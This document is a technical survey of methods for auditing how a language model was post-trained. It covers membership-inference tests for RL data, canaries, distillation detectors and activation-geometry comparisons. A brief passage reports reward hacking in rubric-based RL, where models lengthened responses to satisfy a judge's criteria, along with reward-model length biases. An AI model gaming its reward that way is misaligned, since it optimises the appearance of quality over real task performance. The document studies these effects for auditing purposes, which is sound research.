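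The readers may also have favoured SFT. They were instruction-tuned models that may well have been trained on GSM8K or similar solutions, and SFT taught the tested models to write in that style. RL traces could have been harder to guess from because they were unfamiliar, or because they reached the last calculation later. The experiment covers one dataset and responses of at most 256 tokens, and it doesn't test the theorem about reward.

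### Cleaned traces and hidden traces

A developer can remove oddities from reasoning traces before release for reasons unrelated to a verifier. After R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek sampled new traces from the model, kept only those with right answers, and discarded any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". It used about 600,000 of the cleaned examples in the next round of SFT. For some other tasks, DeepSeek had an existing model write the traces in short paragraphs and a conversational tone. The released model's style therefore comes partly from this editing.

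SFT can also teach a model that never had RL to write in the style of an RL-trained model, so a strange trace is weak evidence that the model that wrote it had RL.

Verifiers often can't see the traces because many commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning, which leaves out the repetitions, language switches and unreadable passages that a verifier would look for. If the service bills for hidden reasoning, the token count still gives the length of the original trace, but SFT can produce long traces as easily as RL can.

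## Tests for whether a given problem was used in RL

The style of a trace doesn't separate RL from SFT, so a verifier can ask the narrower question of whether the developer used particular problems in RL. The method, called membership inference, compares two groups of problems on one model, so it doesn't require the parent checkpoint. Problems in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. Most work on membership inference aims to catch contamination, where a developer trains on a benchmark's problems, which inflates the model's score.

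A membership test gives each problem a score. AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for calibration, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.3, the member scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank non-members above members.

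### Why unusually likely text is a poor clue

Tests for pretraining and SFT data look for unusually likely text, and the usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2. The SFT loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so training on a text directly lowers its perplexity.

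Verifiable-reward RL leaves no such fixed text to examine. It makes the rollouts that earned reward more likely, but the person running the test doesn't have those rollouts. Generating new answers and measuring their perplexity doesn't help much, because RL also makes answers to unseen problems more predictable.

An experiment in *Behavioral Canaries* by Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) supports this directly. They put a random ten-token string into documents, ran RL on some models with the documents in the prompt and on others without them, and checked whether the string had become more likely. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.54, indistinguishable from chance.

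Tao and colleagues adapted five existing tests to detect whether a problem was used in RL, applying them to the model's own answers. Three use token probabilities, a fourth measures how much an unrelated prefix changes those probabilities, and the fifth compares the wording of repeated answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tests' average AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

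### Self-Critique

Low entropy alone doesn't identify a trained problem, so Tao and colleagues test how firmly the model holds to one solution. The verifier gives the model a problem and takes its top token at every position, which produces one fixed answer. The verifier then presents the problem again with that answer attached and asks for a different line of reasoning. Recording the entropy at each token gives one list for each answer, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the score is

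$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(N_1,N_2)}{\max(N_1,N_2)}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths of the answers and zeros fill out the shorter list. A high score means that the model failed to change course, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign of membership.

The cosine compares the lists position by position. Suppose the entropies of the first answer are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 bits, and the second answer is the same except for one fully predictable token added at the start. The second list is then 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the cosine is zero even though the reasoning is identical. A high score therefore probably requires the model to repeat much of its first answer almost token for token.

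The test needs probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its AUC was 0.70 with the top three tokens and 0.72 with the top fifty. The test could therefore be run through services that report only a few probabilities per token.

To know which problems were members, Tao and colleagues ran the RL themselves. They added half of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and half of those from 2025 to a corpus of 46,000 mathematics problems, and trained on each one twice. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, knights and knaves (K&K) and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which no model could have seen in pretraining. The main results are AUCs:

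| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | K&K | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.76 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The RL algorithm made little difference. On K&K puzzles with a smaller Qwen model, the AUC was 0.61 for PPO and GRPO and 0.60 for DAPO. Self-Critique had the best average on every model, though a simpler entropy test scored 0.77 on the SAT puzzles with Qwen. The AIME figures are rough because each comes from 15 members and 15 non-members, which gives an AUC of 0.72 a standard error of about 0.09.

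The method is less accurate when the problems were already in the model's pretraining data. Tao and colleagues used PPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, which many pretraining corpora contain, including half of its test problems. The AUC was only 0.59 over the whole test set and 0.54 on a random tenth of it, but 0.88 on the tenth with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Performance also falls to near chance if the second prompt leaves out the model's first answer.

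The signal isn't specific to verifiable-reward RL. On a Llama model trained with preference data, the AUC was 0.62 after both PPO and DPO.

### Structural convergence

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only text. The team first trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen base model with GRPO and with DAPO for 200 steps, and looked for three-word sequences that recurred across many answers to the same problem. Recurring pieces of symbolic reasoning, such as an equation written in the same form, increased fastest. After 50 steps, there were 856 of these on trained problems and 840 on unseen ones. By step 200 the counts had risen to 4,673 and 3,476, so answers converged on unseen problems too, but less.

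Their score, Min-kNN Distance, measures this convergence. The verifier samples 32 answers to a problem and computes the edit distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Each answer's nearest-neighbour distance is its distance to the most similar other answer. The score is the mean of the $k$ smallest of these:

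$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\text{NN}_{(t)}(x)$$

Here $\text{NN}_{(t)}(x)$ is the $t$-th smallest nearest-neighbour distance for problem $x$, and $k$ is normally 10. A low score suggests membership.

For a small example, take the price of three $2 pens and a $4 book, and count every word, number and symbol as one unit. The model gives three solutions of ten units each:

| Solution | Text | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest neighbour |
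|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pens cost 6 so 6 + 4 = 10 | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | The pens cost 6 and 6 + 4 = 10 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | Add 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

Solutions A and B differ in one unit of ten, so the distance between them is 0.1. C shares only its last four units with either, so its distance from each is 0.6. With $k=2$, the score is the mean of the two smallest nearest-neighbour distances, 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.1. If the three distances between solutions to another problem were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the nearest-neighbour distances would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score would be 0.5. The pens problem therefore looks more like a member. C doesn't raise its score because only the smallest distances count, so a model that has settled into a few recurring solutions still looks converged even if it sometimes produces a different one.

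Zhang and colleagues tested the score on four models that other teams had trained with verifiable-reward RL, using three different algorithms. They took 300 problems from each model's published RL data as members and 300 from other benchmarks as non-members. The AUCs were 0.72 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, 0.66 for JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, 0.75 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and 0.76 for SimpleRL-32B. On four models that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. The average over all eight models was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, the best of the six rival tests.

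The public-model results are less convincing than they look. Perplexity, which should not detect RL membership, averaged 0.67 on those models and came within 0.04 of the new score on two of them. On the puzzles, where members and non-members are of the same type, it averaged 0.53. The most likely reason is that the two groups of mathematics problems differ in some way unrelated to training. The non-members include AIME problems and other hard sets, and a model probably gives more varied answers to harder problems whether or not it trained on them.

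Paraphrasing the members lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score captures how the model reasons and does not depend on the exact wording. But the AUC would also stay about the same if the score reflected the type or difficulty of the problems, since a paraphrase preserves both.

The test is less accurate with fewer sampled answers and at lower temperatures, where all answers look alike, so it could be weaker on a service that hides its temperature setting. It is also less accurate on code than on mathematics, with an AUC of 0.69 versus 0.80 on a model trained with RL on both, probably because correct programs can take more forms.

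### LaRA

A verifier who has the weights can look inside the model. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a model handles a memorized problem differently when a key fact is removed from it. The verifier has another language model write $K$ similar problems with different numbers, then replaces one key fact in each with a blank and writes several paraphrases of each blanked version.

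The model under test reads all these texts. At each layer, the verifier averages the model's internal activations over the tokens to get one vector per text. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the vectors for the original problem with and without its key fact, and $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K$ are the same differences for the similar problems, the first two measures are

$$\text{RSM}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert-\mu_S}{\sigma_S},\qquad \text{DC}=\cos\big(\Delta_0,\ \bar\Delta\big)$$

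where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K$, and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. RSM is large if losing the fact disturbs the model more on this problem than on its neighbours. DC is large if the disturbance points the same way as on the neighbours. The remaining measure, RSI, is the spread of the vectors for the paraphrases, standardized against the neighbours in the same way as RSM. A low RSI should indicate memorization.

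Finally, the verifier standardizes the measures against problems known not to have been used in RL, reverses the sign of RSI, and averages over all layers. The test therefore requires access to the model's activations and a set of these unused problems.

Gwak and colleagues applied LaRA to three public models. For each model, the members were 30 problems from its own RL data, and the non-members were 30 problems from AIME 2026, which appeared after the models did. LaRA's AUC was 0.80 on LIMR, 0.63 on Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and 0.54 on Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math. It beat the other tests on LIMR, but perplexity (0.68) and Self-Critique (0.70) did better on Eurus, and no test worked on Olmo.

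The members were also easier than the AIME problems. Before this RL, the Qwen base model solved 8 of the 30 Eurus members in at least one of five attempts, but only 1 of the 30 AIME problems. For LIMR, the counts were 6 and 0. Gwak and colleagues then ran more RL with GRPO on 1,000 problems that included the 30 members. If LaRA detects memorization, its AUC should rise after two more passes over the same members. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on Eurus, but on LIMR it fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.81.

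A better-matched check used K&K and SAT puzzles after one and two passes of RL. LaRA scored 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR, which is some of the strongest evidence for the method. But the paper's figures are not always consistent. In LaRA's score, a high DC is supposed to indicate membership, yet in an appendix LIMR's members have much lower DC than non-members at every depth. Self-Critique's AUC on Eurus after two passes is given as 0.78 in one place and 0.70 in another. With 60 problems, the 95 per cent interval for the 0.70 figure is 0.55 to 0.85.

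### Behavioral canaries

The other three tests examine problems that the developer chose. A canary is material that an auditor plants beforehand so that they can later detect whether it was used in training. Chen and colleagues designed theirs to test whether a company has broken a promise not to train on documents its customers upload.

The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks questions about them, and adds an instruction to insert a distinctive string, such as eleven random capital letters, if the marker is present. When the marker is present, the auditor rates answers that include the string slightly higher. If the company trains a reward model on these ratings and the documents, the reward model learns to score answers with the string higher when the marker is present, and RL then makes the language model somewhat more likely to produce the string in those cases.

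After training, the auditor takes new documents with and without the marker and computes

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(d,q)}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(m\mid d_{\text{trig}},q,y_{\text{pre}})-\log\pi_\theta(m\mid d,q,y_{\text{pre}})\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the string, $d$ a document, $d_{\text{trig}}$ the same document with the marker, $q$ the question, $y_{\text{pre}}$ the beginning of an answer and $n$ the number of pairs. A positive $s$ means the marker makes the string more likely. The auditor needs an account that can upload and rate, and afterwards needs access to token probabilities.

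Chen and colleagues simulated this with Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using PPO and GRPO on two datasets, document questions and meeting summaries. For each dataset they trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without, and planted canaries in 1 per cent of the data. The AUCs were 0.756 and 0.762. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the test detected 67 and 60 per cent of the models trained with the documents.

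On the question-answering data, $s$ averaged 0.08, so the marker made the string only about 8 per cent more likely. The reward models had learned a much stronger preference, but only 17 to 23 per cent of it reached the language models. The proportion was similar for PPO and GRPO. When canaries made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the signal disappeared.

One per cent of InstructGPT's 31,000 RL prompts would be 310 interactions, which an auditor could manage. The number would be higher for larger datasets, or if a company filters or deduplicates its logs, but Chen and colleagues tested neither condition. SFT on the highly rated answers would probably create the same association, though they didn't test this either. The method doesn't work for a model whose training finished before the auditor planted the canaries, or for RL in which a program sets every reward.

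### The results side by side

| Test and who ran it | Access | Who trained the models | What the score separates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | a few token probabilities | Tao and colleagues | AIME problems and puzzles, trained or not | 0.61–0.76 |
| Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | the same | other teams | RL data from other benchmarks | 0.48–0.58 |
| Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | the same | Zhang and colleagues | puzzles, trained or not | 0.43–0.54 |
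| Min-kNN Distance, Zhang and colleagues | text only | other teams | RL data from other benchmarks | 0.66–0.76 |
| Min-kNN Distance, Zhang and colleagues | text only | Zhang and colleagues | puzzles, trained or not | 0.57–0.80 |
| LaRA, Gwak and colleagues | activations, clean reference set | other teams | RL data from AIME 2026 | 0.54–0.80 |
| LaRA, Gwak and colleagues | the same | Gwak and colleagues, from public models | puzzles, trained or not | 0.62–0.82 |
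| Behavioral canaries, Chen and colleagues | planted data, token probabilities | Chen and colleagues | models trained with or without the documents | 0.76 |

The canary result isn't comparable with the rest, because its AUC is for ranking whole models and the other AUCs are for ranking problems. The LaRA figures come from different members than the Min-kNN figures and from a tenth as many problems. The methods can be compared fairly only within one study, where the main surprise is Self-Critique. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two base models as Tao and colleagues on the same kinds of puzzle, with nearly the same settings, but got Self-Critique AUCs of 0.43 to 0.54, while Tao and colleagues reported 0.63 to 0.67. Each figure is based on about 100 puzzles, so chance could explain a gap of 0.1 but is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.24 on one SAT model. Neither paper explains the difference.

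Min-kNN Distance and LaRA were both tested on models that their inventors hadn't trained. In every case the developer had published the RL data, so the researchers knew which problems had been used. None of the four studies tested a model whose RL data are secret, although a verifier would usually face such a model.

### What a verifier can conclude

An AUC of 0.70 is poor for judging whether any single problem was used. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of non-members flags only 18 per cent of members. If 1 in 100 candidate problems is a member, about 96 per cent of the flagged problems will be non-members.

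Sets of problems are much easier to judge than single problems. At the same AUC, the average scores of the two groups lie 0.74 standard deviations apart. With 100 problems in each group, the standard error of that difference is 0.14, about a fifth of the gap. Averaging also makes any other difference between the groups, such as difficulty, easier to detect, so the choice of control problems matters more than the choice of test. The verifier could use control problems from the same source that appeared after the model's release, or run the test on the parent checkpoint too and measure how much the gap changed. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gwak and colleagues report their detector's AUC on the parent.

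With good controls, a positive result shows that the developer trained on the set, but not necessarily with RL. Zhang and colleagues' score separated the distillation problems from others with an AUC of 0.76 on OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on another model's reasoning traces. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a membership attack on on-policy distillation that samples fresh answers from the student and compares the student with a reference model. A positive result is strongest as evidence of RL when the problems come with only short answers, because SFT would need written solutions to copy. Even then, the developer could have had another model write them.

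A negative result is only weak evidence that a model had no RL training. The developer may have used other problems, and a verifier who doesn't know the RL data can only test guesses, such as problems from popular public datasets. Some problems used in training also leave no trace, because GRPO makes no update on a problem that the model always or never solves.

A developer can also limit what membership tests find. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts GRPO to bound the effect that including any single prompt can have on the trained model. It treats all the answers to one prompt as a single record, caps that record's influence on each update and adds noise. The guarantee protects one prompt at a time and weakens as the number of prompts grows, so a test that pools hundreds of problems might still succeed even if a test of one problem cannot.

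## Telling supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and verifiable-reward RL apart

A membership test can be positive after either SFT on written solutions or RL, and most of the other signatures can also appear after either. Nobody appears to have published a classifier that identifies which method was used to train a finished model. The closest work compares groups of models whose training the researchers already know.

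### The closest thing to a classifier

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to write function calls, which are commands to other software. They ran SFT, DPO and GRPO several times each from the same starting weights. They tested whether each method changed the model's internal activity more than a rerun of that method would.

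To read that activity they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite the activations at one layer as a short list of active features. They fed each model 500 pieces of ordinary text, recorded which features at layer 14 were active together with which at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. For two models with link sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, the distance is

$$D = 1-\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

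If the models share 9,700 links, the two sets together contain 10,300, and $D$ is 0.058.

| Method | Distance from the starting model | Distance between two runs of the method |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT moved the model well beyond the distance between reruns. GRPO did not, although it improved the model's function calls. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, because this comparison can't rule out a change that every run shares.

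The SFT and DPO ranges don't overlap. If the method made no difference, four runs of each would separate this cleanly by chance one time in 35. A threshold of about 0.045 would therefore pick out the SFT models here, but it wouldn't distinguish DPO from GRPO. The separation might also come from step size, because the SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the DPO runs.

Chen and colleagues also prove that comparing a starting model with $k$ reruns can never give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect. If training changed the model no more than a rerun does, any of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Reaching the usual 0.05 level therefore takes 19 reruns, and a verifier would need the developer's post-training recipe and a great deal of compute to do them.

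They found that a few features received a large share of the link weight in the GRPO model, but this alone is not evidence of an effect of RL, because the top 1 per cent of features already received 42.7 per cent in the starting model. They also withdrew their claim that DPO's effect grew with training length, after finding that using a different type of GPU shifted the measurement by about as much as rerunning the training did.

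*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also compared internal features. It found that SFT and RL models both share most of their features with the base model, and differ from each other in the rare features that are specific to the trained model. That difference could become a test, but a verifier would need to calibrate it on models whose training is known.

### What a preference reward adds

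Unlike verifiable-reward RL, RLHF uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. The reward model learns those people's preferences, along with any shortcuts that predict them. Length is the best documented shortcut. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on response length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT in chat models.

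Newer reward models don't all have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them preferred a right answer to a wrong one on school mathematics, with the right answer written either concisely or verbosely:

| Reward model | Right answer concise | Right answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
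| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa did better when the right answer was long. The other four did better when it was short, which suggests that they are biased towards short answers, at least in mathematics. RLHF with one of those four might not lengthen answers to mathematics questions at all.

A rubric falls between a preference model and a program: it is a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. The evidence is correlational, but length plausibly helps because a response that mentions more things is more likely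 to mention the required ones.

Verifiable-reward RL can lengthen responses too. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, attribute the growth to inefficient reasoning, in which the model writes more and more for a slightly better chance of being right. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites another cause, a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The original GRPO averages the update over the tokens in an answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is penalized half as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000.

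Total length therefore doesn't separate RLHF from verifiable-reward RL, but comparing the length of the reasoning with that of the visible answer might. A preference model usually scores the answer the user sees, while a program checks little of that answer beyond the final result, so RLHF should mainly lengthen visible answers and verifiable-reward RL should mainly lengthen reasoning. A verifier could measure the two parts separately on easy factual questions, which need neither long reasoning nor a long answer. This predicted difference is a conjecture, and SFT on suitable examples could produce either pattern.

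A developer can also remove the signal. Li and colleagues multiply each reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=0.5$, chosen here for illustration, a right answer of average length keeps two thirds of its reward and one twice as long keeps half. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO produced responses averaging 5,788 tokens with 87.2 per cent accuracy. The modified reward gave 2,405 tokens and 88.7 per cent.

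People also commonly attribute heavy formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) and agreement with the user's opinions to RLHF. The reasoning is again that raters may like both, while a program that checks a number would not reward either. There appear to be no measurements comparing these habits across SFT, RLHF and verifiable-reward models trained from the same parent. Agreement would be easy to test by asking a question with a known answer twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong answer. Without the parent and an SFT-only version for comparison, frequent agreement with the wrong answer would only show that some stage of training had encouraged it.

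### RL stays closer to its starting point

The evidence for a difference between SFT and RL is stronger. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or RL (GRPO). The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and RL models that performed equally well on the new task. RL left performance on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered it, most sharply in mathematics. They found the same difference in a robot-control model.

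They then looked for a quantity that predicted how much a model forgot. The best one was the KL divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the starting model $\pi_0$ on the new task, which can be estimated from $N$ responses sampled from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The starting model is the first argument of this divergence, the reverse of the order in the RL penalty. In the earlier example, where an even split becomes 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.74 bits instead of 0.53.

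Running RL to convergence on a language model takes a lot of compute, so the main test used a toy task. A small network learned to respond to a handwritten digit by naming any digit of the same parity, and forgetting meant getting worse at recognizing clothes. In this task, a curve modelling forgetting as a function of KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change. In the language models, the KL curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

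SFT and RL models fell on the same curve, so KL divergence doesn't identify the training method. It separates the two only because RL tends to reach a given skill with less divergence, and a verifier with one finished model has no SFT model of equal skill to compare it with. A small divergence could come from RL or from a short SFT run that taught the model little.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof. Take the example used earlier, in which a model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and third are right. Many output distributions are always right, but they lie at different distances from the starting model:

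| Distribution | 2nd answer | 3rd answer | Divergence from the starting model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting proportions kept | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Six to one | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| Always the second | 1 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Always the third | 0 | 1 | 2.32 |

The distances here are measured in the same direction as the penalty, because the distance in the other direction is infinite once the model never gives a wrong answer. According to the proof, policy-gradient RL ends at the distribution closest to its starting point among those that always give a right answer, which here is the first row. SFT ends at the distribution of its training examples, which could be the last row.

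The proof assumes that every update is an exact best fit, or that the errors add up to a finite total. Small gradient steps may not satisfy either condition. In the simplified model of Cui and colleagues, the second answer becomes six times as likely as the third, as in the second row. So RL probably finds a nearer solution than SFT on outside answers usually does, but not the nearest one.

This study did not include RLHF training. RLHF usually has a KL penalty, which should also keep the divergence small, so this measure probably couldn't tell RLHF from verifiable-reward RL.

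### The source of the text matters more than negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could keep a model near its start. It trains on the model's own responses, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four objectives on the chemistry task:

| | Model's own responses | Responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE: small KL divergence | SFT: large |
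| Right and wrong answers | GRPO: small | SimPO: large |

1–0 REINFORCE, which gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, behaved like GRPO. This weighting amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled as it learns. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used right and wrong answers written by other models and behaved like SFT. These results are consistent with the sparsity controls of Mukherjee and colleagues.

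This finding seems to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, who found that subtracting the group's average reward affected the shape of a LoRA update, while the source of the text hardly did. Both can be right, since the two studies measured different things, but together they make it hard to classify a model trained on its own correct answers. Such a model would look like RL by its KL divergence and like SFT by the geometry of its update, and even people would disagree about what to call it.

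### When SFT copies an RL-trained model

Distillation, which is SFT on another model's outputs, is the hardest case. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and the student matched its teacher's balance of learning and forgetting within noise. They conclude that the model's final distribution matters, rather than the algorithm that produced it. If that held in general, no test of the finished model's behaviour could distinguish an RL-trained model from a good distilled copy.

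This control used only the toy digit task, and their language-model experiments contain an accidental counterexample. For mathematics, they built the SFT data by sampling up to 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1 and keeping one that was correct. SFT on those answers caused the sharpest forgetting of any task, so an RL-trained teacher is evidently not enough to make SFT resemble RL.

The two cases probably differ in how close the teacher's outputs were to what the student would have written. The toy teacher's outputs were presumably close, because RL had moved the teacher only a little from a similar network. R1's long traces were far from anything the small Qwen model would write. If so, distillation would produce two kinds of misleading model. A student of a closely related teacher would show small, RL-like changes in its weights and outputs, while a student of an unrelated teacher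 would show SFT-like changes but write like a model that had RL.

Distillation can pass on some ability with very little data. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled small models on about 1,000 answers each. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 39.8 to 53.4 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, and from 75.8 to 79.9 per cent on school problems. A 4-billion-weight Gemma model improved from 38.1 to 53.4 per cent on the school problems. These are favourable cases, because the researchers excluded the five of their 24 students that didn't improve. Style is passed on just as easily, as the spread of "wait" through SFT on reasoning traces showed.

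### What distillation detectors achieve

A verifier who finds evidence of a teacher has an alternative explanation for RL-like outputs. Rawat and colleagues test for one by comparing the student with a reference, usually the checkpoint before distillation. For an answer $y$ from a candidate teacher to question $x$, the score is

$$f = \ell_R(x,y)-\ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the average loss per token of the student and the reference. Suppose the student's loss on teacher A's answers is 0.50 and the reference's is 0.70, while on teacher B's answers they are 0.60 and 0.65. A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher, with a margin of 0.15.

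When the test used the student's loss alone, without comparing it with the reference, it never identified two of the three true teachers, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the teacher from 4 candidates, for 19 students the researchers trained | 100% |
| Name the teacher from 10 candidates, for 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 7 of 7 |
| The same, using only R1's final answers | 0% |
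| Decide whether a teacher is among the candidates, for students unseen in calibration | 82.9% |
| The same, for teachers unseen in calibration | 60.5% |

The test found the right teacher after as few as 32 training examples. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder, because the verifier needs a threshold for the margin. Half the cases in the last two rows had the true teacher removed, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The size of the margin depended mostly on the teacher, and a threshold set on some teachers transferred poorly to others. Students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, were especially hard to detect (1 of 7 detected).

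The collapse without reasoning traces is a serious limitation, because the companies whose models are most worth copying often hide those traces. All the students were tested right after distillation, so the results don't cover models that had RL afterwards. Identifying a model's teacher doesn't rule out RL, since a developer can use both distillation and RL.

For models of unknown history, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, and ranked OpenAI's o1 among the most likely teachers of DeepSeek-R1. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. The OpenAI-generated answers in DeepSeek's pretraining data could produce the o1 result without deliberate distillation.

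The owner of a teacher model can choose among its possible output tokens to leave a pattern that a student will absorb and the owner can later detect. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) did this successfully for mathematics, dialogue and code, even without knowing the student's architecture. A verifier would need the owner's help to use such a pattern. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that tests for problems used in RL address a different kind of training, because distillation makes a student imitate particular tokens.

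### Several methods in one model

Most commercial models have gone through SFT, preference training and verifiable-reward RL, so a verifier usually has to detect each stage in a model that the other stages have also changed.

Chen and colleagues measured this on Tülu 3, whose developer released a checkpoint after every stage. They again compared links between internal features, this time in an 8-billion-weight Llama model:

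| Stage | Distance from the checkpoint before it |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.331 |
| DPO | 0.204 |
| Verifiable-reward RL with PPO | 0.042 |
| Verifiable-reward RL with GRPO | 0.094 |

The two RL models, both trained from the DPO checkpoint, were 0.097 apart. The RL stage had therefore moved the model no further than the two RL models were from each other, although they also differed in algorithm and recipe. A verifier with only the base and final models would see a large change made almost entirely by SFT and DPO. The weight changes in Klear-Reasoner were even more lopsided.

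The effects of training stages on outputs don't simply add up in this way, because a later stage can overwrite what an earlier one taught. RL did this to "wait" in one Qwen model, and DeepSeek's second round of SFT did it to R1's untidy traces. The finished model's style is therefore a better guide to the last stages than to the first, while the size of the weight change reflects the heaviest stage, whenever it happened.

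Membership tests may be more durable, since a developer has no reason to undo what a model learned from a set of problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether the signal survives a later training stage on different data. A verifier who can choose what to request should ask for the checkpoint between stages, which makes it possible to examine each stage separately.

### How far several weak signatures add up

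If no single signature identifies the method, a verifier can combine several. Bayes' rule gives the odds of one explanation against another after seeing evidence $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{P(\text{RL}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{SFT}\mid a,b)}=\frac{P(\text{RL})}{P(\text{SFT})}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{RL})}{P(a\mid\text{SFT})}\times\frac{P(b\mid a,\text{RL})}{P(b\mid a,\text{SFT})}$$

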